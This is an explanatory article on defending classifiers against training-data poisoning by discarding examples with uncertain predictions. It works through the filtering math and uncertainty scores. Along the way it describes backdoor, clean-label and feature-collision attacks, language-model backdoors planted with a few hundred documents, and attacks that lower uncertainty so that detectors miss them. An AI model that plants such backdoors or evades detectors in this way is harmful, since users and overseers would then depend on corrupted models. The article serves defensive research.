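# Filtering training data by predictive uncertainty as a defence against poisoning

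## What is data poisoning, and what does an uncertainty filter do?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves once it is in use. An uncertainty filter is one defence against it. The defender measures how uncertain a model's prediction is for each training example, discards the examples with the most uncertain predictions and trains a new model on the rest.

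A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It is trained on examples that each pair an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "frog" or an email with the word "spam". CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its outputs fit the labels as closely as it can. The trained classifier then gives every class a probability, and these sum to one. A sharp picture of a frog might get 0.97 for "frog", while a blurred animal might get 0.40 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and small values for the other classes. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and uncertainty can be measured from how the probabilities are spread across the classes.

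Attackers have already poisoned working systems. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists several cases in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter after less than 24 hours because users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam classifier. On VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples, someone caused a ransomware family to be misclassified by submitting many near-copies of it. These attacks were possible because the systems kept updating on whatever data they received.

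### Kinds of attack

An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs. In early attacks on spam filters, the attacker sent spam full of words that appear in legitimate mail, and the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, raised the test error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23% by adding only 3% poisoned data. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs. It requires little knowledge of the model, though NIST notes that it may take a large percentage of poisoned examples to degrade a model's overall performance.

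A backdoor attack is meant to leave a model's performance on ordinary inputs intact. Gu and colleagues built the first one, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch, called the trigger, to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image with the patch. Testing on clean images gives little warning of the attack, because the model still classifies them correctly.

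BadNets leaves mislabelled examples in the training set, such as a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit", and a person checking the labels could find them. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the inputs slightly and every label stays correct. Sometimes this is the only option because the attacker doesn't control the labels. In malware classification, for example, anyone can submit a file, but anti-virus software assigns the label.

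Feature collision is a clean-label method that does harm through correctly labelled examples. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. A neural network turns an image x into an internal representation φ(x). The attacker picks a target image z that the finished model is meant to misclassify, and looks for a small change δ to a training image x that minimises ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖². The altered image still looks like x and carries the correct label for x, but its internal representation is close to that of z, so the model learns to give z the same label. This is a targeted attack, which aims at particular inputs and needs no trigger. Clean-label backdoors also exist, and they typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with changed labels.

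### What the attacker and the defender control

Steinhardt and colleagues model poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game starts with n clean examples. The attacker sees them and adds εn poisoned ones, and the defender trains on the combined set without knowing which examples are which. The attacker is also assumed to know the defender's algorithm, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks. Other work lets the attacker modify existing examples instead of adding new ones. The two setups give slightly different percentages because adding examples enlarges the set, so poison equal to 3% of the clean data makes up 2.9% of the combined set. The poisoning rate, p, always means the poisoned share of the set the defender receives.

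How large p can realistically be depends on where the data comes from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public corpus for training language models. Cinà and colleagues seem right to regard attacks that need control of most of the training set as unrealistic.

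The defender controls training, which excludes cases where a company gives its data to an outside contractor and gets back a finished model, since the contractor could ignore any filter. Many defences also need a set of examples that someone has verified as clean. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on a rival cleaning method, reports that one such defence uses 20% of the training data as its verified set by default, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. The paper also cites a test of five such defences, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of the verified set was poisoned. An uncertainty filter doesn't need a verified set, because its scores can come from a model trained on the suspect data.

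### From outliers to uncertainty

The filter belongs to a family of defences, older than deep learning's dominance, that find odd examples and delete them before training. The usual rationale, given by Cinà and colleagues, is that poison has to differ from the other data to affect the model, so it should look like an outlier. In 2008 Cretu and colleagues cleaned network traffic by training several models on different subsets and letting them vote. Nelson and colleagues tested emails one at a time and dropped any that lowered the spam filter's accuracy. NIST mentions the defence closest to an uncertainty filter, used for network intrusion detection, in which the defender trains several models and uses the variance of their predictions to clean the data.

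Outlier removal has worked against some poisoning attacks. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) examined poison optimised to do maximum damage to linear classifiers. The optimisation did not require the poisoned points to be inconspicuous, so they lay far from the genuine data and a simple pre-filter caught them. Flipped labels did less damage to an undefended model, but they were much harder to detect and so were more harmful once the filter was in place.

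The poison can also corrupt the detector. Working with images of handwritten ones and sevens, Steinhardt and colleagues deleted points that lay too far from the centre of their class. When the defender knew the true centres, no attack could push the test error above 7%, even with 30% added poison. But a real defender would have to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, and in that case the attacker shifted the centres and raised the error to 40%. An attacker can interfere in the same way with a scoring model that learns from suspect data.

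### The filtering procedure

An uncertainty filter replaces distance from the other data with a model's doubt about an example. The procedure has six steps.

1. Train a scoring model, usually on the whole suspect training set.
2. Run it on every training example and calculate an uncertainty score from its predicted probabilities. The usual choices are entropy, mutual information, variance and Kullback-Leibler divergence, which *UNBUS* (2022), a paper on detecting botnets, lists side by side.
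3. Rank the examples from least to most uncertain.
4. Discard a fraction d from the uncertain end. This makes it a keep-low filter. Some defences cut at the other end: *PSBD* (2024) flags the examples with the lowest uncertainty as backdoored.
5. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
6. Measure how well the new model works and how much of the attack has survived.

Retraining from scratch takes time, but continuing to train the old model on clean data instead is unreliable. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a backdoored language model, the backdoor faded only slowly over more than 1,700 further training steps.

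Step 6 needs two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer. An indiscriminate attack has no trigger, and its damage is the loss of clean accuracy. A backdoor can raise attack success with almost no change in clean accuracy, so a defender who checks only clean accuracy can miss it. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports that a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make attack success jump, while clean accuracy stayed near 94.7%.

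A third measure, AUROC, evaluates the uncertainty ranking before any filtering. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean one. At 100%, every poisoned example ranks above every clean one, and at 50% the ranking is no better than chance. Below 50%, poisoned examples tend to have lower uncertainty than clean ones, so a filter that keeps low-uncertainty examples will tend to keep the poison. *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), an early attempt to find poison through model uncertainty, reports its results as AUROC.

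AUROC summarises the whole ranking, but the filter uses a single cutoff. Suppose that 5% of a training set is poisoned and that the poison is spread evenly between the 60th and 80th percentiles of uncertainty. The AUROC is then about 71%, which looks respectable, but a filter that discards the most uncertain 20% of examples removes none of the poison.

### When filtering beats random deletion

Whether a filter helps comes down to a short calculation. Take N training examples, of which pN are poisoned. The filter discards dN examples and in doing so catches a share r of the poison. What remains is p(1 − r)N poisoned examples in a set of (1 − d)N, so the new poisoning rate is

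**p(1 − r) / (1 − d)**

The poisoning rate after filtering is lower than the original rate p only if the fraction of poison removed, r, is greater than the fraction of data discarded, d. Under random deletion, r equals d on average, so the rate stays the same. A filter that discards a fifth of the data must therefore remove more than a fifth of the poison for its ranking to do better than random deletion.

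With 50,000 examples, 2,500 of them poisoned, and a filter that discards 20%, three outcomes look like this:

| Share of poison caught | Poisoned examples left, out of 40,000 | New poisoning rate | Clean examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 1.25% | 8,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 0% | 2,500 | 6.25% | 10,000 |

In the bottom row, the defence makes the data worse, because the filter keeps all the poison and discards 10,000 of the clean examples that diluted it. The last column shows that the filter discards clean examples in every case. Even a perfect ranking would lose 7,500 of them, because the filter discards 10,000 examples and only 2,500 are poisoned. If the training set contained no poison, the same rule would still remove a fifth of the examples.

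In practice, some filters do no better than chance. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a close relative of uncertainty filtering on a language model that attackers had taught to refuse certain requests. The filter removed the examples with the highest loss, meaning those whose labels the model predicted worst. Of the 10,000 training examples, 1% were poisoned. Discarding half the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, which by the formula leaves a poisoning rate of 1.04%, slightly above the original 1%. The paper conjectures that the poisoned refusals did not stand out because the model had already learned to refuse during its safety training.

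When filtering lowers attack success, the drop could come from the smaller training set rather than the ranking. Deleting the same number of examples at random and retraining tests for this. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports this control for a filter that ranks image-text pairs by features other than uncertainty. Against one backdoor, BadCLIP++, random deletion left attack success above 87%, while the filter reduced it to about 4%.

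The formula is limited because a lower poisoning rate need not mean a weaker attack. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were too few. Where the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack succeeds, the relevant measure is how many remain after filtering, pN(1 − r). Random deletion leaves pN(1 − d), so the filter still does better whenever r is greater than d, but it may leave far too many poisoned examples to stop the attack. In the best row of the table, 500 remain.

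Li and colleagues' filter caught 91% of the poison from an attack named ToxicTextCLIP. In a separate check, deleting only the poison the filter had detected left attack success at 79%, while deleting all of the poison lowered it to 1.55%.

A keep-low filter therefore relies on the assumption that poisoned examples are concentrated among the most uncertain ones, enough that the discarded fraction contains well over its proportional share of them.

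## How is the uncertainty of a training example calculated?

A poisoned example's position in the ranking depends partly on how the defender defines uncertainty. To calculate a score, the defender first obtains several predictions for the same input from models that fit the training data about equally well, then reduces those predictions to one number. The choices at these two steps are largely independent. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that any method that produces a set of predictions can be combined with any measure calculated from such a set.

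Several predictions are useful because a single one can't distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a handwritten character that could be a "5" or an "S", and with a mushroom that may or may not be poisonous. The uncertainty about the character is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and no amount of study removes it. The uncertainty about the mushroom is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge, and learning about mushrooms resolves it. A single network might give 50/50 in both cases. Several networks trained on the same data should all give about 50/50 for the character, but for the mushroom some may predict "poisonous" and others "edible".

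Gillis and Trappenberg call the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the type of model and the input features.

### Where the predictions come from

In theory, the predictions should come from Bayesian inference. It starts with a probability for every possible setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and updates those probabilities on the training data D. The result is the posterior, P(w | D), which is high for weight settings that explain the data well. The probability of class c for an input x is then an average over all settings:

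**q(c | x, D) = ∫ q(c | x, w) P(w | D) dw**

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for any but the simplest networks, so in practice people average the predictions from a limited number M of weight settings. There are three common ways to get these settings.

A Bayesian neural network stores a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The distribution is usually a bell curve, and training fits its mean and spread, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. To score an input, the defender draws a complete set of weights from these curves, runs the input through the network, and repeats with a new draw. Another approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo, samples weights more faithfully but takes far more computation.

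Monte Carlo dropout needs only one ordinary network. Dropout disables a random selection of the network's units at each training step. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the trained network makes predictions. Each pass then disables different units, so the same input gets somewhat different probabilities each time.

An ensemble is a set of networks, each trained from different random starting weights. Ensembles commonly have five networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that.

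The survey's cost estimates, in multiples of what one ordinary network costs, are:

| Method | Training | Predictions for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network with sampled weights | about 2× | one pass per weight sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1× | one pass per dropout sample |
| Ensemble of M networks | M× | M passes |

Training a filter's network usually takes more compute than calculating the uncertainties. Running 20 dropout passes on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes one million passes, while training one network for 100 epochs on the same images takes five million, plus the work of updating the weights. Including the final retraining, the whole procedure takes roughly the compute of two training runs if it uses dropout and six if it uses an ensemble of five networks.

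Ensembles take more computation but give better uncertainty estimates. Gillis and Trappenberg describe them as the de facto gold standard, though their lead narrows once the individual networks' probabilities match how often they are right. The usual explanation for the lead is that many quite different weight settings fit the data, and these settings lie in separate regions with poor settings in between. Independently trained networks end up in different regions. Dropout and the usual Bayesian networks sample around a single region, so they tend to understate epistemic uncertainty.

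Ensembles can also understate uncertainty. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue that networks trained in the standard way first learn the input features most strongly correlated with the label, so separately trained networks tend to rely on the same features. In a small three-class problem, neither an ensemble nor dropout produced a model that assigned a test point to one particular class, although models that did so would have fit the training data well.

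Dropout has estimated uncertainty poorly on some toy regression problems. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Bayesian neural network and a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves, both became less certain inside the gap, but the dropout network's uncertainty stayed almost constant. Combining dropout networks with different starting weights largely fixed this, but it requires training several networks. Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects dropout.

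*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) notes that the spread of the dropout predictions depends on the probability of keeping each unit active, which the user sets arbitrarily, and that the spread vanishes when this probability is one. A filter also scores the training points themselves, where *NOMU* (2021) found dropout's estimates badly wrong. In one regression example, dropout's estimated uncertainty at every training point was more than 100 times the noise level.

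Some of these errors don't affect a filter, because it uses only the order of the scores, which would stay the same if every score were multiplied by 100. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout squeezed one uncertainty score, mutual information, into a narrow range, and concluded that this might be good enough where only relative scores matter. The flat uncertainty that Djupskås and colleagues observed would be a more serious problem, because a score that hardly changes with how much the model has learned about an example would rank examples largely by chance.

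### The four scores

Let K be the number of classes and M the number of predictions for an input. Let q_m(c) be the probability that prediction m assigns to class c, and q̄(c) its average over all M predictions. Logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise.

**Predictive entropy** measures how spread out the average prediction is over the classes:

**H(q̄) = −Σ_c q̄(c) log q̄(c)**

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes have equal probability (2.303 for ten classes). It measures total uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic together. It is the only one of the four scores that a defender can usefully calculate from a single ordinary network's output, although with one network it does not reflect what other plausible models would have predicted. Some backdoor defences sum the entropy during training instead of measuring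 it once.

**The mutual information score** subtracts the average entropy of the single predictions:

**I = H(q̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(q_m)**

The subtracted term represents aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty within each model's prediction. The remainder represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from differences between the models. The score is also called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Active learning means choosing which unlabelled examples to have labelled, and the score is high where a label would reveal most about which of the plausible models is right. The score can't be negative or exceed the predictive entropy, and it is always zero when there is only one prediction.

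**Predictive variance** measures directly how far the single predictions scatter around their average. A common version averages over the classes:

**V = (1/K) Σ_c (1/M) Σ_m (q_m(c) − q̄(c))²**

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the total uncertainty for each class, q̄(c)(1 − q̄(c)), into the average of q_m(c)(1 − q_m(c)), which is aleatoric, and the variance of q_m(c), which is epistemic. Here q_m(c) is the probability that model m assigns to class c, and q̄(c) is its average across models. The variance of q_m(c) is therefore an epistemic score, but for models that predict a number, such as Bayesian linear regression, "predictive variance" normally includes the aleatoric noise too.

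**Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how far one probability distribution, a, lies from another, b:

**KL(a ‖ b) = Σ_c a(c) log(a(c) / b(c))**

It is zero if the distributions a and b are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the result. Its meaning as an uncertainty score depends on which two distributions the defender compares.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each assign probabilities to two classes. For input A, both models give (0.5, 0.5). For input B, one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99). For input C, both give (0.99, 0.01).

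| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Average entropy of the single predictions | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 | 0 |
| Predictive variance | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Mean KL divergence from the average prediction | 0 | 0.637 | 0 |

For B, the average prediction has entropy −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.693. Each individual prediction has entropy −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056. The difference, 0.637, is the mutual information. The two probabilities for the first class, 0.99 and 0.01, are each 0.49 from their average, so their variance is 0.49² = 0.240, and the variance for the second class is the same. The KL divergence of either prediction from the average is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.637.

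Input C scores low on every measure, so any filter that keeps low-uncertainty examples would retain it. Entropy is the same for A and B. Mutual information and variance differ between A and B, but both are zero for A and C. A filter that ranks by mutual information would therefore be as likely to keep an example on which both models are completely undecided as one on which both are 99% sure. If an attacker's changes made an image ambiguous to every model, entropy would detect this but mutual information would not.

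Mutual information and variance usually rise and fall together. Smith and Gal (2018) offered a reason in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Replacing log q with its simplest approximation, q − 1, reduces the formula for mutual information to the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. For B, that sum is 0.480, while the exact mutual information is 0.637.

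The approximation is loose enough that the two scores can rank examples differently. Suppose two models estimate the probability of the first class as 0.6 and 0.4 for one input, and as 0.99 and 0.85 for another. The first input has the higher variance (0.0100 against 0.0049), but the second has the higher mutual information (0.039 against 0.020). This is because mutual information gives more weight to differences between probabilities close to zero or one. Most predictions on a well-fitted training set are in those ranges, so the choice of score could change which examples a filter discards.

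### What KL divergence adds

Two natural ways of using KL divergence only reproduce the other scores. One is to measure how far each single prediction lies from the average prediction and take the mean. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

**(1/M) Σ_m KL(q_m ‖ q̄) = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c q_m(c) log q_m(c) − (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c q_m(c) log q̄(c)**

The term before the minus sign is the negative of the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the second term, log q̄(c) is the same for every m, so averaging over m replaces q_m(c) with q̄(c). With its minus sign, this term becomes −Σ_c q̄(c) log q̄(c), the predictive entropy. The total is therefore H(q̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(q_m), the mutual information, so two rows of the table are identical.

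The other way is to compare the average prediction with the uniform distribution u, which gives every class a probability of 1/K:

**KL(q̄ ‖ u) = Σ_c q̄(c) log(K q̄(c)) = log K − H(q̄)**

Since log K is a constant, this ranks examples in the reverse order of entropy. A and B get 0 and C gets 0.637. The sign is easy to get wrong. A defender who mistakes high divergence from uniform for high uncertainty, and discards those examples, will remove the most confident predictions and end up with a keep-high filter.

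KL divergence adds information when it compares models with each other. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) sets out nine measures of uncertainty, which differ in which model makes the prediction and what is used in place of the unknown truth. The simplest compares two particular models, such as the current one and its previous version. For input B it gives 0.99 ln 99 + 0.01 ln(1/99) = 4.50. Another averages the divergence between one chosen model and each plausible alternative. This suits a defender who wants to know whether to trust that particular model, the case Schweighofer and colleagues studied in 2023.

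A third variant averages the divergence over all ordered pairs of models, including each model paired with itself. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) shows that this average is never smaller than the mutual information. For B, the average is 2.25, because two of the four pairs match a model with itself and have zero divergence.

The divergence between two models' predictions can be infinite if one model gives a class a probability of zero and the other doesn't. Very small probabilities can dominate the score for the same reason. Comparing each model with the average avoids this, because the average includes a share of every model's prediction.

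### The label an example carries

None of these formulas uses the example's given label. The sums run over all the classes and treat them alike. Changing a label in the dataset after training the scoring model would therefore not change any uncertainty score.

Unlike the entropy, the training loss depends on the label. For a classifier it is normally −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the model gives to the label y. If input C is labelled as the first class, its loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.010. If it is labelled as the second, its loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.605. Its entropy is 0.056 in both cases. The entropy is the average loss over the possible labels, weighted by the model's probability for each: 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) describes a similar relation for BALD, which weights the information each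 possible label would provide by the model's probability for that label. It also derives a separate score for cases where the true label is available.

The uncertainty score does not use the example's label directly, which matters most for label flipping. Suppose an attacker relabels a clear picture of a frog as "truck", and the scoring model has learned what frogs look like without memorising this label. The model gives "frog" a probability near one, so the loss is very high and the uncertainty very low. A filter that removes high-loss examples would discard the picture, but one that keeps low-uncertainty examples would retain it. The false label can raise the uncertainty score only indirectly, by changing what the scoring model learns during training.

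*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes a filter that uses the label. It discards examples if the classifier assigns a very low probability to their given label, retrains on the rest and checks the whole dataset again. It worked with poisoning rates of up to 10%.

A different quantity that also goes by the name "mutual information" is easy to confuse with BALD. Yang and Weng (2025), in *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, measure the dependence between inputs and their given labels. For an input x with label y, the basic quantity is

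**log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]**

An example's pointwise mutual information is high when its image and label occur together more often than they would by chance. Yang and Weng estimate this by compressing the images and counting near neighbours, which doesn't require predictions from several models. A clear "7" among other images labelled "7" gets a high value, and a mislabelled image gets a low one. Their filter therefore keeps examples with high values, unlike a keep-low filter based on BALD.

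In their tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, mislabelled images consistently got negative values. Filtering raised a simple classifier's accuracy by up to 15% over random selection. Images with added random noise kept stable scores as long as the digit remained recognisable. That is desirable for ordinary data cleaning, but it suggests that the small alterations in a clean-label attack might also pass the filter.

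### Do the scores measure what they are meant to?

Smith and Gal made an early attempt to find out which of these scores detects manipulated inputs. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model, rather than poisoned training data. They reasoned that adversarial examples lie away from the natural images the model learned from, and that epistemic uncertainty should be high there.

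The first experiment blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Blending them in a compressed representation produced plausible in-between digits, while blending their pixels directly produced images unlike anything in the training set. Entropy rose in both cases, but mutual information stayed roughly level for the plausible digits and peaked for the unnatural images, as the theory predicts.

The next test used photographs of cats and dogs, with 20 dropout passes for each image. Smith and Gal measured how well each score separated adversarial images from ordinary and noisy ones. These are the AUROC figures for the smaller of two attack strengths:

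| Attack | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 73% | 7% |
| Momentum iterative method | 66% | 5% |
| Fast gradient method | 56% | 43% |

Entropy detected adversarial images with an AUROC of 7%, which would become 93% if the ranking were reversed. That is better than mutual information achieved, although Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful. The adversarial images had unusually low entropy because these attacks raise the probability of a wrong class, so a filter that keeps low-entropy examples would have kept most of them.

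The paper also found a weakness in Monte Carlo dropout. Smith and Gal compressed MNIST to two dimensions, turned points across that plane back into images and mapped the network's uncertainty about each one. The map looked sensible near the training data, but further out it had "holes", where the network confidently classified meaningless shapes as digits. A small ensemble of dropout networks removed some of the holes, though Smith and Gal warned that even the ensemble was not guaranteed to match the true posterior.

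Later work has criticised mutual information itself. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) calculate the score for a model with no information about the true class probability. In a two-class problem, this ignorance might be represented by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The mutual information is then only 0.28, out of a maximum of 1 with base-2 logarithms. It reaches 1 when every probability except exactly 0 and exactly 1 has been ruled out, which requires a lot of information. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

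Their experiments supported this objection. When they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels, performance fell sharply, but the ensembles' mutual information stayed very low. The objection may matter less for a poison filter than in general, because disagreement between plausible models is one effect a defender might hope poison has.

The scores also depend on the size of the model. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that mutual information shrinks as networks become wider, even when their accuracy hardly changes. He suggests that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble does, so separately trained wide networks give nearly the same predictions. A filter with a fixed threshold would therefore discard fewer examples as its scoring model grew. A filter that discards a fixed fraction of examples may not have this problem. In Kirsch's tests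 on MNIST, the wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, even though their mutual information was lower.

Using only a few predictions limits how high the mutual information can be. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that it can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of classes or the number of predictions, whichever is smaller. With two models, as in the worked example, the maximum is 0.693 however many classes there are. Having few predictions also biases the estimate downwards.

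The limits are tighter when the models are confident. If one model gives a class a probability of 1 and another gives it 0.99, the predictive entropy is 0.031 and the mutual information is 0.0035. No other pair of two-class predictions with that entropy has a higher mutual information. In this range, the average entropy of the single predictions always exceeds the mutual information, so the two can't vary independently. Christensen and colleagues found many CIFAR-10 images with both values close to zero, even though they used images held out from training. Predictions on the training images are likely to be more confident still. Adding models to the ensemble relaxes the limit, but each one requires another training run.

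In 2024, Schweighofer and colleagues tested the argument that mutual information should recognise unfamiliar inputs better than entropy does. They used ensembles of ten networks and 16 pairings of a familiar image dataset with an unfamiliar one. Predictive entropy was among the best scores overall, and an epistemic score came first in only one pairing. In active learning, mutual information matched entropy on MNIST but did worse on a harder dataset of clothing images. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports an active-learning comparison in which BALD came out ahead, although it tended to be the worse estimate of how much the model would eventually learn. The paper recommends treating all these scores as imperfect estimators.

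In one of the 2024 tests, however, Schweighofer and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images by varying amounts, and the epistemic scores detected intermediate corruption better than entropy did and the highest level about equally well. An image with a small trigger or a faint perturbation is probably more like a corrupted CIFAR-10 image than like one from a different dataset, so entropy's good results on unfamiliar datasets are a weak reason to prefer it in a poison filter.

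## Why expect poisoned examples to be uncertain, and does the expectation hold?

The case for a keep-low filter starts from the same premise as outlier removal, that poison has to differ from the clean data to change the model. The difference may be in the input, such as a patch that no genuine photograph contains, or in the label, such as "truck" on a picture whose near-twins are all labelled "frog". Because the attacker usually controls only a small share of the data, many models with different weights that fit the clean data equally well should disagree on the poisoned examples, some applying the ordinary rule to them and others making an exception. Mutual information and predictive variance are high when models disagree like this.

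Suppose ten plausible models classify an image of a frog with a patch as either "frog" or "truck". Seven are unaffected by the patch and give "frog" a probability of 0.95, while three have learned to associate the patch with "truck" and give "truck" 0.95. The mutual information is 0.43, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the predictive entropy is 0.63. If all ten models have learned the association, the mutual information is zero and the entropy drops to 0.20.

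This is also the argument's weakest point. Disagreement requires some plausible models that did not learn the poison, but the attacker wants every model trained on the data to learn it. If a backdoor works on nearly every triggered input in every training run, plausible models will mostly make the same predictions on those inputs, so uncertainty will be low. High uncertainty is most likely when the poison is too scarce or too weak to work reliably.

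Some evidence suggests that effective poison does stand out. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied targeted attacks that add small perturbations to training images. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's weights, and only some of the poisoned images could get close enough to the target's gradient for the attack to succeed. These images moved away from their original class in gradient space and became isolated, and dropping examples from sparse regions of that space during training eliminated them.

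However, an isolated gradient does not imply an uncertain prediction. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit for class c is q(c), the model's predicted probability for that class, except for the given label y, where it is q(y) − 1. If the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.99 and the label is "truck", the gradient is almost as large as it can be, but the entropy of the prediction is close to zero.

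### Adversarial inputs at test time

Researchers had already applied the same reasoning to adversarial examples, expecting high uncertainty because the altered images should lie away from the training data. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) tested this on MNIST digits altered so that the classifier would label them as zeros, and reported that predictive entropy could detect them. It also noted that some attacks may escape detection because they change the image so little that it stays near the real data. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) measured uncertainty as the variance over 50 dropout passes, and found that it was distributed differently for adversarial digits than for normal digits or digits with equally large random noise.

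Later that year, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors, including the variance-based one. Smith and Gal described it as a partial exception to the detectors' general failure, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, count it as broken.

Smith and Gal themselves saw a reason for doubt. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so an attack that makes the average prediction very confident forces both down, however good the Bayesian approximation is.

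Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code behind Smith and Gal's cat-and-dog experiment. Statistics from the test batches leaked into the network's predictions. The code cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly. It also applied softmax twice, which keeps standard attacks from working properly (softmax turns a network's outputs into probabilities). With the faults corrected, rejecting the most uncertain inputs was no better than rejecting inputs at random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. The 73% AUROC that Smith and Gal reported for mutual information is therefore unreliable, and their very low figures for entropy probably are too.

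Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests with four kinds of Bayesian network. Half of the test inputs were clean and half adversarial. They ranked the inputs by total uncertainty (the predictive entropy), rejected the most uncertain, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. This is essentially a keep-low filter applied at test time. If the network classifies every clean input correctly and every adversarial input wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible 12.5%. In the table, the plain attack only tries to cause misclassification, while the two-stage attack also tries to lower uncertainty.

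| Source of the predictions | MNIST, plain attack | MNIST, two-stage attack | CIFAR-10, plain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| A bell curve for each weight | 35.3% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8% | 17.5% | 20.8% |

The plain attack was enough to make three of the four networks assign lower uncertainty to adversarial inputs than to clean ones. A cruder, one-step attack did not have this effect, and scores against it on MNIST ranged from 75% to 89%.

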